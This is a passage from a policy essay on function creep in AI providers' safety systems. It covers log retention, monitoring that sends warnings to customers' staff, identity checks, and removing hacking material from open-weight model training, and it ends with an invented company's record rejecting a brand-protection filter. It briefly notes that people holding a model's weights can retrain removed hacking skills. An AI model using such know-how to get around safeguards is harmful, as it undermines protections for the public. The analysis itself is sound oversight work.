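This is a limit, but it depends on what "safety" means. Anthropic has described its restriction on building frontier models as a safety measure, so it could search the logs for customers who are developing competing models without breaking its promise. There is no public evidence that it has done so. A promise to search only for listed topics, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and stolen passwords, would rule out that search.

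In June, Anthropic's list of covered models included exceptions that let the company keep data for longer during "a safety investigation" or when the law required it. The current retention page replaces the investigation exception with one for any data that Anthropic's automated safety systems have flagged. An automated flag takes less work than an investigation, so the exception may now be wider, although the new wording might just describe the old practice more exactly. A public record of changes would settle the question.

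Business customers pushed for and won stricter limits. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that stores the logs in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's software looks for signs of misuse and sends any warning to the customer's staff rather than Anthropic's. Eligible customers can use Fable without data retention until the system is ready. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* advises buyers to ask whether "zero retention" also covers technical data and safety signals.

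Customers pay for the storage and, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, must provide staff to handle the warnings. The design works well when a thief has stolen an employee's password, but less well when the customer itself is misusing the model, because its staff can ignore the warnings.

OpenAI is trying to avoid keeping the conversations at all. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) reported in August that early customers were testing "Private Safety Processing", which sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. Like the destruction of DNA samples in Britain, deleting the text prevents anyone from finding a new use for it. But it removes the evidence that a wrongly flagged user or an auditor would need, and OpenAI could still add new subjects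 to the signal.

### Removing dangerous material from training

A company can also try to make the model less capable of the dangerous task, so that a filter has less to catch. This is most useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters.

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model amid growing fear that AI would make hacking easier (AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026)). It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

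The removal roughly doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. One likely reason is that hacking draws on general programming skill, which the company wanted to improve. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* also describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so leaving material out of the later training would not erase what K3 had already learned.

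This method needs no logs or identity checks, and it never interrupts a conversation. But it removes skills from the model for defenders as well as attackers, and a company cannot restore them for a verified professional by changing a setting. Someone with the model's weights can also train the missing skills back in.

Filtering training data doesn't prevent function creep either. A developer could leave out material on a political event or a rival's products as easily as material on hacking. The model would then seem to know little about the subject, and the user would get no refusal or reason code.

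### New systems that could creep

Verified access and retained logs reduce some of the harm of a wide filter, but they do so by creating a register of people and a store of their conversations. Such records have a long history of being used for new purposes.

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists three broad purposes for its identity checks: preventing abuse, enforcing its policies and meeting legal obligations. The company promises to use the data only to confirm who someone is, but its partner Persona, which holds the documents, may also use them to improve its fraud prevention.

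In April 2026, TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access 'certain capabilities'* described identity verification as a condition for using some features. A privacy policy due to take effect in July also covered accounts that Anthropic had flagged, mainly for possible fraud. Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* said that owners of flagged accounts might be able to appeal by proving their identity instead of being banned immediately.

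Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, a comparison of two versions of Anthropic's help page, shows that the stated purposes did not change. The April version already included "routine platform integrity checks", so the record does not support calling the later use function creep. The original purposes were broad enough to cover that use, which is a reason to want narrower ones.

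OpenAI has also found several uses for identity checks. Before the cybersecurity programme, it announced that organisations would have to verify themselves to use its latest models. In *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*, a Forrester analyst expected this to help the company block developers from hostile countries and tie each developer to a single client. These were guesses, but they show that one check could serve several purposes.

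The greatest risk comes from combining identity with logs. In April, businesses with zero data retention could not join Anthropic's cyber programme, according to its *Cyber Use Case* form. The programme still requires retention by default but exempts some customers. A security researcher who wants fewer blocks may therefore have to give the company her passport and a month of records about the weaknesses she is investigating. As with Aadhaar, the identifier makes otherwise separate records easy to link.

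Governments may also want those records. Anthropic's pages warn that it must respond to valid legal demands, a warning the Singaporean government failed to give about TraceTogether. But a warning does not protect the researcher, and it would help more if the company deleted her documents after verifying her, kept only the result, and treated any new use of that result as a new purpose that needs its own entry in the public register.

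### A purpose record for a brand rule

A company can more easily apply the limits together if it has to fill in one page before it changes a filter. For example, an invented company called Larkfield has an AI model that handles two million requests a day for businesses that build products on it. Its marketing department wants the filter to block answers that criticise Larkfield or recommend a rival.

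| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Filter | Runs on every product built on Larkfield's model |
| Registered purpose | Preventing serious harm from biological weapons and cyberattacks |
| Proposed rule | Block answers that criticise Larkfield or recommend a rival |
| Reason | Marketing received 11 complaints about embarrassing answers in 90 days |
| Kind of purpose | Commercial, and new to this filter |
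| Link to the registered purpose | None |
| What people expect | The public register mentions only weapons and cyberattacks; some customers run price-comparison sites |
| Intended blocks | About 12,000 requests a day |
| False positives | 30 of 10,000 harmless test requests outside the rule, or 0.3% |
| Ceiling for commercial rules | 0.05% |
| Use of safety logs | Not allowed for building, testing or enforcing this rule |
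| Decision | Rejected for the shared filter; allowed as an optional setting that starts switched off |
| Conditions | Separate classifier that meets the ceiling; a "brand rule" label; an appeal form; no effect on account bans; expires after six months unless renewed |

At a rate of 0.3%, the rule would wrongly block about 6,000 requests a day on top of the 12,000 it was meant to block. Over 90 days, that makes about 1.6 million blocked requests, compared with 11 complaints. Marketing could fairly reply that most embarrassing answers go unreported. If there were a thousand for every complaint, Larkfield would still be blocking about 150 requests to prevent each one, and none of those answers would have injured anybody.

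A better classifier would not change the decision about the shared filter. Even with no false positives, the rule would still block 12,000 legitimate answers a day, including many on the price-comparison sites, for a reason unrelated to weapons or hacking.

The optional setting lets each business choose whether to apply the rule. Larkfield can switch it on in its own customer service chatbot, where nobody expects a recommendation for a rival. The classifier first has to meet the ceiling, for example by making no mistakes on 6,000 harmless requests. The testers have to write those requests or get them from people who agreed to this use, because taking them from the safety logs would use the logs for a commercial purpose.

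Larkfield's chief executive could still overrule the decision. She would have to put her name and reason in the public register before the rule took effect, and the businesses that depend on the model would have time to object or find another supplier.
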